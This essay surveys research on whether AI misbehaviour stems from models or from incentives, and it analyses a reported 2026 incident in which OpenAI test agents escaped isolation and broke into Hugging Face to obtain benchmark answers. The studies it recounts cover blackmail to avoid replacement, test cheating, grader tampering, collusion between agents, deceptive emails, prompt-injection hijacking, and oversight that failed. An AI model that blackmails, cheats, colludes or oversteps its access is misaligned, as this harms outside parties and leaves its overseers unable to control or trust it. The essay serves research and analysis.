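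List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares such organisations with AI. Both are non-human agents with goals, and both can do things for which it is hard to hold any individual responsible. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it capable of moral agency or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that the first condition is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check an AI's quality. It also argues that a liability agreement fills the gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. A contract that passed all liability to a shell company would meet List's second condition without making anyone answerable.

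The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* notes that people create and shape corporations, which makes group agency a sort of artificial agency. But the comparison has limits, because a corporation has to act through people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. It also can't be copied quickly and in large numbers, as an AI system can.

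A market resembles an AI even less than a firm does. A firm has procedures for reaching a decision, and a court can order it to change that decision, whereas the production web has no board and takes no votes. Critch avoids calling such processes agents. Interactions between firms can produce harm even if each firm's own decisions are consistent and lawful. Regarding corporations as a kind of misaligned AI doesn't explain that harm, though it may be right about certain corporations.

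The contrast between corporations and AI also depends on who works in the corporation. If AI systems replace the expense firm's clerks, managers and finally directors, the firm will still have a name, a bank account and a legal duty to pay taxes, but it will have no people who could refuse an order.

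## Experiments that vary the model or its incentives

Critch chose the endings of his production web stories, so they can't show how much of a harm comes from competition and how much from the models. Experiments can help separate the two, and researchers have run several, mostly in simulated markets where language models play sellers or firms.

### Training on an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effects of training models on market feedback. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, the model wrote competing pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with assigned characters, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most customers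 had chosen. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the customers' comments.

El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content. After the second kind of training, Llama won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Its campaign statements won about 55% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests, and the share containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%. These shares rose even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

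The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic (188.6% for Qwen's posts). For sales and elections, it also pairs one trained model's gain in popularity with another's rise in deception. Figures from the same model are less striking but mostly show the same pattern. The simulated customers' preferences also seem realistic, since human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

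In one exception, Llama's social media posts became more popular while the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by details such as age and income, instead of by a biography. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They didn't compare the trained models with ones trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself.

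The incentive in this experiment worked by changing the model. In the final test, the trained and untrained versions had the same instructions and audience, so the difference in their behaviour came from their weights. A shop that bought the trained model would get the extra deception even if the shop did not want to mislead anyone, and removing the incentive at that point would not remove it. The result therefore supports the institution-centred view about where the extra deception began and the model-centred view about what a deployer has to deal with. The studies of reward-seeking have the same ambiguity, because developers choose what their graders reward.

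### Fines and a written prohibition

Changing the incentives without retraining the model gives a cleaner test of the institution-centred view. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues did this in *Institutional AI* (2026) with a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could sell two products, with instructions to maximise the firm's long-run profit. Each agent could see recent prices, quantities and market shares and keep notes, but it could not message its rival.

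An earlier study by Lin and others found that agents in this position tend to divide the market, with each firm taking the product it can make more cheaply. Dividing the market raises both firms' profits. In that study, the price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity sold. Firm A can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, while firm B's costs are the other way round. If each firm chooses its best response to the other's output, it sells about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both prices are then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm sells only the product it makes more cheaply, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800, while customers get fewer goods and pay more for them.

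Either firm could briefly earn another 200 a round by selling 20 units of its rival's product, but the rival would probably retaliate. Cooperation here benefits the firms at their customers' expense, whereas in the earlier game about supervision it would have benefited the firms and might have benefited the public too.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4 according to how far the firms had divided the market, compared with competing firms that had the same costs. They measured specialisation, which is how unevenly each firm split its output between the two products, and concentration, which is the sum of the squared market shares for each product. Concentration is 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. A run scores 0 if neither measure is above the competitive level, and 4, or severe, if concentration is more than 80% above that level or specialisation is high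 enough. With the costs above, concentration is 0.54 under competition and 1 if the firms divide the market completely, which is 86% higher, so complete division scores 4.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In one, the agents had no rules about competition. In another, their prompts told them not to collude, divide the market or restrict output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring them. In the third, a program checked each round's public figures for signs of collusion and imposed penalties, which began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could end in suspension from the market. Firms could regain good standing by competing for several rounds. The experiment used three models, and each played against either a copy of itself or one of the other two.

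| Average score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 Mini | Grok-4 Fast | All runs, including mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2.80 | 2.93 | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition | 2.73 | 3.60 | 2.40 | 3.02 |
| Enforced rules | 1.93 | 2.07 | 1.53 | 1.82 |

With enforced rules, the average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8, and the share of severe cases fell from 50% to 5.6%. All six pairings improved. The written prohibition did not reliably improve results. Under it, 44% of cases were still severe, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market more than it had without any rules. No run under any condition scored 0, so enforcement did not end the behaviour. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, so most agents changed course after a penalty instead of being deterred from the start.

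This is the strongest evidence here for the institution-centred view, because the same models behaved very differently under different rules. But it probably overstates how much customers gained. The program penalised concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two measures to score the result. An agent could improve its score by spreading its output across both products while keeping prices high. Total profits fell by about 16%, but the firms were also paying fines.

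The enforced rules also gave agents more information than the written prohibition did. Each round, an agent learned whether it was under review and what it could do to recover, such as diversifying across products. Some of the improvement may come from this repeated, specific advice. To separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines, the researchers would need a condition with the same notices but no penalties.

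The written prohibition failed as a prompt instruction, but this doesn't show that trained values would fail. The researchers call this condition "Constitutional", but warn readers not to confuse it with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a set of principles. None of the agents had received special training against collusion. The prompt also told them to maximise profit and then prohibited one of the most profitable strategies. A model that had learned to treat competition law as a firm limit might have resolved that conflict differently.

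### The framework behind the fines

The enforcement program came from a broader proposal in a companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). Pierucci and colleagues start from two premises that a supporter of the model-centred view could accept: that training can give models goals their developers did not intend, and that capable models may disregard instructions that conflict with those goals. They add that individually well-aligned agents can still collude when they interact. They conclude that safety should depend on what the agents can do and what the consequences will be, rather than on what happens inside the models.

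Their framework borrows from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. With Sue Crawford, she distinguished norms, which set out what people must do, from rules, which also specify the consequences of not doing it. On this account, a prompt that forbids collusion is only a norm. Pierucci and colleagues place training in the same category, because a trained model also complies only as far as it has absorbed the norm.

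The framework turns norms into rules with a *governance graph*, a public diagram of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the events that move it from one to another. The full rules are in a file that both people and machines can read. One program, the Oracle, checks the agents' visible behaviour for violations, and another, the Controller, applies the penalty set out in the file. In the market experiment, the programs also recorded every decision in a log that they could add to but not alter, so an auditor could check their actions later.

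To deter collusion, the expected penalty *pS* must be at least Δπ, where *p* is the chance of detection, *S* is the penalty and Δπ is the agent's gain per round from colluding. In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round. A fine of 35% of its 1,800 profit would be 630, so it would deter the firm only if the program detected collusion at least 56% of the time. A fine of the whole profit would need a detection rate of only about 20%.

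Pierucci and colleagues also argue that rules are easier to check than agents. Two agents that are safe alone might be unsafe together, so an inspector would have to examine every pair, and there are 45 pairs among 10 agents and 499,500 among 1,000. With rules, the inspector could check them once and then track only each agent's standing. This advantage depends on the rules covering every harmful way the agents could interact. A rule against market division, for example, would not stop two agents from both lying to customers.

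The framework also depends on the model more than the paper suggests, because responding to penalties is itself a disposition. Kolt doubted that fines could deter software, and these fines worked because the agents had instructions to maximise profit, which the fines reduced. An agent that had a different goal, or that failed to connect the fines with its own behaviour, might ignore them. Penalties also come after the act, which is enough for overpriced goods but not for irreversible harm.

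### False claims between vending businesses

In both experiments, researchers deliberately changed the agents' training or penalties. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) instead observes how often agents misbehave as conditions change during an ordinary competition. The competition is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which about four AI agents run competing vending machine businesses for a year. Each agent starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices and can email its rivals. Its instructions are to run the business profitably, and they neither encourage nor forbid dishonesty.

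The study covered 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years and 13 models. Li and colleagues counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to coordinate prices or a factual claim that the simulation's records contradicted. By this standard, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, with at least one in each of the 20 simulations. In one simulation, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that a rival join several other sellers in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

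Low stock and a recent misaligned email from the other party both seemed to make an agent more likely to send a misaligned email. The odds were 1.58 times as high with low stock and 1.65 times as high after a misaligned email. Either increase would raise a 12.6% chance of misalignment to about 19%. The link with earlier misaligned emails also held when the researchers compared each agent with its own usual behaviour, so it can't be explained only by dishonest agents tending to write to one another. The link with low stock was weaker and no longer statistically clear when two other AI models classified the emails. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, though the researchers had little data on it.

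This is some evidence that an agent's situation matters, but Li and colleagues did not control the situation. An agent with little stock may also have more deliveries to track, and so make more mistakes. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, many of which may have been errors. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had read those records within the previous day. Where summaries of the sender's reasoning were available, they confirmed a misaligned intention in only 15% of flagged emails, which is a minimum because the summaries can omit a motive. But a false claim about a payment causes a problem for the supplier whether the agent lied or misread its accounts.

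The models' rates of misaligned email also varied widely, from 3.5% to 38.1%, although some models sent very few emails. A model's rate was unrelated to how well it ran a business alone, and stronger models did not target weaker ones. Greater capability therefore did not bring more dishonesty in this setting, though the choice of model may still have mattered. Rates differed much more between versions from the same developer than between developers, so a customer would learn little from knowing only which company made the model.

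The researchers compared running a business with and without rivals only on measures such as profit and survival. On average, models earned less than half as much when they had rivals. An agent without rivals had nobody to send this kind of email to, so the comparison can't show whether competition itself makes agents less honest.

### When competition could help the user

Competition might protect people from misaligned AI. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can sometimes do almost as well with several biased AI systems as with one that is perfectly aligned. Its example is a doctor who consults AI systems funded by rival drug companies. Each system's objective combines patients' recovery with a bias towards its sponsor's drugs. Because a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, the biases cancel out when averaged.

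Suppose drug A would benefit a patient by 10 and drug B by 6. Each company values the patient's benefit, plus 5 if the doctor prescribes its own drug or minus 5 if the doctor prescribes its rival's. If misleading advice leads the doctor to prescribe B, company A gets 6 − 5 = 1. Company A could get 10 + 5 = 15 by offering an honest system that the doctor would choose instead. It has a strong reason to do so, so the misleading advice can't last.

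The general result uses the same reasoning. Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted combination of the providers' goals is within a small error ε of the user's own goal. They also assume that each provider commits to a fixed way of conversing, and that the user can evaluate all the providers and choose the best. In equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing only its own system, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system. If the user were doing worse than that, any provider could win the user over by offering the perfectly aligned system. In equilibrium, none would want to, so they would all have to prefer the outcome that is worse for the user. They could not all prefer it, because their goals combine to something very close to the user's.

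The proof depends on the assumption that the biases cancel. If every drug company earns more when doctors prescribe any drug instead of exercise, averaging their goals will not remove the bias towards drugs. Sellers in *Moloch's Bargain* have a similar shared interest, since each gains from a convincing exaggeration. Their customers also can't tell whether a claim is true before choosing, whereas the doctor in the proof knows how useful each system will be.

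Collina and colleagues tested how easily biases might cancel by asking one model to judge ethical scenarios and rate films under 100 differently worded prompts. A weighted combination of the answers came closer to the target judgements than the answers to any single prompt. They found a similar pattern when they compared AI answers with human responses to opinion polls. These results make it plausible that biases cancel when errors vary from one system to another. They provide less evidence about a bias that all developers share because they all profit from it.

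Competition can therefore make AI more or less honest, depending on what customers reward and what they can check. This supports the institution-centred view that market design matters, but not the stronger claim that competitive pressure always makes AI more dangerous.

### Different models on the same tasks

The opposite experiment keeps the task the same and changes the model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published such a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and completing a task in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that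 another team was still using and did not report this.

The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also lists two Claude models at 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Because the scenarios were held fixed, differences this large are hard to explain without differences in the models, which supports the model-centred view.

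Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than its Gemini 3.8 Flash, which shows that knowing a model's developer is a poor substitute for testing the model. Google had the same owners in both cases, so ownership alone can't explain the gap. But Google may have spent more on training Neon to behave well, or trained the two models for different customers. A test of finished models can't separate these business decisions from their technical results.

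The lowest rates are also less precise than they look. A model would average 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, so one or two more bad runs could noticeably change its position. Such a change would barely affect the comparison with a model that cheats most of the time. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test, and the tracker can't show how it would behave if nobody seemed to be checking.

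A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe in other respects. Gray Swan also tested whether hidden instructions in a document or web page could take control of an agent. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon least often, 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%. Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which could have been a conflict of interest, but it says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results were unfavorable to Nvidia, whose models were also among the worst for cheating.

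Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". If buyers use the published cheating rates to choose models that cheat less, developers will have a commercial incentive to train their next models to cheat less. Publishing the rates would also bring the market closer to Collina and colleagues' assumption that users can evaluate a system before choosing it.

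In an earlier test, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat. It counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope, using an AI monitor that may have missed some cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. This is weaker evidence about causes than Gray Swan's comparison, because the shared behaviour could come from a disposition that all developers instil or from something about the tasks that leads any model to cheat.

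### Goals and threats in the blackmail tests

Anthropic's earlier *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known attempt to vary an agent's circumstances. It gave 16 models from several developers access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

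The researchers varied two possible causes of harmful behaviour, a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction and a threat to replace the agent. Either was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. With neither, the models almost never blackmailed anyone or leaked secrets. Rates also varied widely between models under the same conditions, so both the circumstances and the model made a large difference. Pierucci and colleagues cite the tests as evidence that written instructions are an unreliable way to control agents.

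Critics objected that the setting was artificial. The short story put the executive's secret close to his plan to replace the agent, which made blackmail an obvious next step. The researchers had also closed off most harmless ways for the agent to protect its goal. A model might have continued the story the way it expected the author to want, without having any general tendency to blackmail people. Anthropic acknowledged these problems. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it thought it was in a test. This makes the result harder to dismiss as play-acting, but a model's stated belief doesn't always drive its behaviour.

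Another objection is that researchers testing for deception often give the agent the goal they claim to discover. This objection is strongest for the versions in which the researchers gave the agent a conflicting goal. It is weaker for those in which they only threatened to replace the agent, because their instructions did not tell it to protect itself.

Later studies found less dramatic misconduct in more varied or ordinary settings. Li and colleagues cite tests by Schoen and others, also from 2025, that used 26 evaluations designed to make breaking the rules attractive. In these tests, o4-mini secretly broke rules in 8.7% of cases and o3 in 13.0%. The vending machine simulation was not designed this way and still produced misaligned emails at a rate of 12.6%, though a false claim about a payment is not equivalent to a covert violation. Neither result shows that an office agent is likely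 to blackmail its manager. Together with the British tests, however, they make it difficult to argue that agents misbehave only when a researcher has written a scenario that calls for it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies deliberately changed both a model's training and the incentives around it. The Cournot experiment comes closest, because it tested three models under three sets of rules. Enforcement lowered Grok-4 Fast's score by 1.67 points and the other two models' scores by about 0.87, which suggests the effect of a rule depends on the model. But each of those figures comes from only 15 runs per condition. The models also came from three companies and differed in many ways, so the experiment can't show which part of their training mattered.

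A better design would train two versions of one model, one on sales alone and one on sales and honesty. Each version would run the same business in the same harness, with and without enforced penalties for deceiving customers. As in the earlier table of careful and careless models, the researchers could see whether honesty training or penalties worked alone, and whether most of the harm occurred only when both were missing. They should measure customers' losses separately from the monitoring that triggers penalties, because agents could learn to satisfy the monitor. They would also need to test scenarios that the penalties did not cover to see whether the version trained on honesty stayed honest.

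Such an experiment would still keep the model fixed once the business opened, while real developers keep training on what sells. The researchers could continue for several generations, retraining each version on the results of its own market. If penalties for deception gradually produced models that stayed honest after the penalties ended, the incentives would have improved the models themselves. Pierucci and colleagues have proposed this kind of training, which they call Reinforcement Learning through Institutional Feedback, but have not yet tried it. If the honest version instead became deceptive wherever there were no penalties, its original training would have protected customers only temporarily.

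## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and its two explanations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test. OpenAI later published enough about its training, testing and response for outsiders to ask what would have happened if one of these had been different, though the incident was not a controlled experiment.

### What happened

OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, accounted for most of the activity that followed. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access. On July 8 some of them escaped the test environment, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems looking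 for the test answers. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat, that some 700 joined the attack, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It announced the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported it to law enforcement. The intruder had obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal data, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Its investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they concluded that the whole intrusion was, from the agent's point of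 view, an attempt to cheat on the test. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the only customer-facing data affected were five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a related test.

The agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This set off an alert on July 19, and by the next day OpenAI's staff had connected it to the attack on Hugging Face. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and concluded that safety must keep pace with capability. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, called the models' actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". It attributed the incident to faults in training, evaluation and the company's response to early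 warnings.

### Facts that point to the models

Nobody directed the individual steps. OpenAI had told the agents to attack programs inside the test, not a company outside it, and some agents recognised the difference in their written reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but went on to consider how it would help reach the solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took this as authorisation. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to join. Since agents in similar positions made different choices, the test's instructions did not make the attack inevitable, and the models had no uniform disposition to attack.

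Many agents kept working for days after they had found the correct answer. They had read about ExploitGym online and believed that its grader would reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to satisfy it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check for cheating, and the extra work did not improve their scores. This resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark's team measured in o3, because the agents' behavior depended on their beliefs about the grader.

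OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, although the website offered no way to set one. It took control of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as the run went on, as did serious cases of agents sharing information without permission. OpenAI believes the unauthorised sharing began as a side effect of teaching models to work in teams.

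### Facts that point to the company

The test prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation. OpenAI had also made them less likely to refuse and had switched off the filters that stop its customers from doing such work. OpenAI had a sensible reason, since testers learn little about how much damage a model could do if it refuses every task. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, called the testing "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, but added that models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Hugging Face, by contrast, had to use an open model to help analyse the attack because commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests.

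Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also let some agents work far longer than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to take part.

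The same persistence is commercially valuable. Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that AI companies want agents that solve problems for long periods without human intervention, and he calls the incident a distorted illustration of that goal.

OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. About a week later the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the July failure had not understood how significant the messages between agents were.

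OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning in much of its other work but did not run them on these tests. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised to learn from another OpenAI post that the company had only recently begun checking whole sequences of an agent's actions. He told Scientific American that such checks should be standard.

### The argument over "rogue"

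Some experts rejected the word "rogue" because the agents were pursuing the objective they had been given. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," said Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, agreed that the models had not developed malicious goals, but he thought "rogue" was fair for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended. Hacking another company, he said, was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. Woodward seems right about the goal, but Hobbhahn's point about the method matters more for prevention, because giving an agent a goal does not authorise every way of reaching it.

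Others shared Khlaaf and Molnar's complaint that such language shifts blame. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame*, Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable says he thinks the word "rogue" distracts companies from strict permissions and network isolation, although a company like his has a commercial interest in such measures. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, writes that the word "locates accountability in the wrong place", because people and institutions bear the consequences and the AI does not. Like Molnar's charge, these objections concern responsibility more than cause, and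 DeBardeleben accepts that alignment still matters. The charge of shifting blame fits OpenAI's August report less well than its July statement, because the report combines talk of misalignment with a long list of the company's own failures.

A third group saw the intrusion as an early loss of control. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, the head of an AI risk nonprofit, who called the attack "GPT's first felony". It also quotes Dean Ball, a vice president at OpenAI, who found it exceptionally troubling that an "ecology" of agents had gone "undetected for weeks". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told KTVU that no language model had previously shown this much autonomy in a cyber operation.

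Narayanan and Kapoor do not count the incident as a loss of control. As The Indian Express summarises their view, the agents were still working on assigned tasks, people could intervene, and there is little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation adds, in *On the Loose*, that the models never left OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have switched them off. This greatly limited how bad things could have become, but OpenAI took eleven days to intervene after the agents got out because it didn't know it needed to.

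The foundation's essay on normal accidents takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex technologies will sometimes fail even under flawless management. The essay compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the machines on the internet and led to the first national computer emergency team. The comparison is useful for thinking about how to respond, but Perrow's theory explains this incident poorly because OpenAI's management was not flawless. Its staff had looked into an earlier stage of the problem two weeks before the attack.

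### Would removing one cause have been enough?

Effective isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the models were inclined to do, but it is less clear what would have made the isolation effective. OpenAI had tested it and repaired it after the July failure, but the agents soon found other unknown flaws. Saxe suggested completely disconnecting the test environment from the outside world, though he said he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup. That would probably have worked, whereas another round of repairs might not have.

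Without the instruction to pursue exploitation, no agent would have been looking for ExploitGym's answers, so this attack would almost certainly not have happened. But something similar might have happened anyway. In May, an agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file it needed for a training task unrelated to hacking. Keeping the customer filters on would probably have stopped the attack too, but according to OpenAI, the filters would also have flagged the agents' work on the test itself, so OpenAI could not have measured what it wanted to.

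Dropping the 198 unsolved tasks would have removed most of the frustrated agents. It might not have been enough, because some of the tasks agents discussed were among the other 700, and one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others.

A model that reliably treated other companies' systems as off limits would have prevented the attack, even with the same test and the same weak isolation. But it would have had to do so in every agent, since some agents refused and the others carried on. Switching to another of OpenAI's models might not have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and a third model, from the same family as Astra, took part in the later break-in at OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). However, Sol's agents had access to the others' discoveries, and the third model used material that earlier agents had left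 behind, so neither case shows what those models would have done alone.

In its most informative experiment, run after the incident, OpenAI varied the harness and system prompt and measured how often a model tried to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt that customers get. This suggests that the model's tendency to attack outside systems depends heavily on the surrounding software and instructions, which OpenAI chose.

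Whether a hundredfold reduction would have been enough depends on the original rate and the number of agents. If 1,200 agents act independently and each has a 1% chance of starting an attack, at least one is almost certain to do so. Cutting each agent's chance to 0.01% lowers the chance of any attack to about 11%. But if each agent's chance falls from 10% to 0.1%, the chance of any attack is still about 70%, even though each agent is very unlikely to start one.

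OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to prevent the breach if someone had stopped the test. But responders also received an alert in June, traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring would probably have prevented the attack if this rule had been in place, but without it might only have produced another warning.

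Several of these changes would probably each have been enough alone, so the other causes remain relevant even if one repair works, as with the careless model and its broad permissions.

### What the public record cannot settle

OpenAI says that rewarding this kind of probing in training may have contributed to the attack. Its evidence is that the behaviour became more common during a training run. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how a model trained without those rewards would have behaved in July. Outsiders can't run that comparison on the research model because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. The claim about monitors applies only to those in use after the incident, not those the company had in July.

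The outside review can't fill these gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13, which leaves out the warnings in May and June. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had asked OpenAI to share complete records with independent researchers, according to Shah's *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (2026). The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*. Petra Molnar warned in The Indian Express that if only the companies that build AI can understand it, they also get to define its risks.

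Future events may not settle the question either, because OpenAI is changing its training, isolation, monitoring and incident response at the same time. If no similar attack follows, nobody will be able to tell from that alone which change was responsible.

The June 27 decision is the least explained. OpenAI has said what the responders advised but not why. They may have thought the activity was harmless, lacked clear authority to stop a test, or wanted to avoid delaying research. Only the last reason would support the claim that commercial incentives caused the attack.

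## Interventions aimed at the model

The new training is the only change OpenAI made after the attack on Hugging Face that alters what a model tends to do when no outside limit stops it. Retraining also changes the model for every customer at once, including firms that never noticed a problem. But a developer can't train a model for every workplace where it will be used, so the value of retraining depends on how far good behaviour carries over to situations the training did not include.

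### Teaching a model not to blackmail

Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's attempt to fix the behaviour it had found in its blackmail tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools, so the model had practised answering dangerous questions but not behaving well with access to somebody's inbox. Kutasov and colleagues think the model misbehaved because, in this unfamiliar setting, it fell back on what it had absorbed from human text, including science fiction in which AIs turn on people. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

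Researchers trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different material and tested them with fictional opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training material | Millions of tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 | 3% |
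| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of good conduct made little difference by themselves, but they helped much more when the AI in them explained what was at stake. Conversations in which the AI gave advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with less than a twentieth of the text, even though the AI had no tools in them and the person it advised faced the temptation. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the subject.

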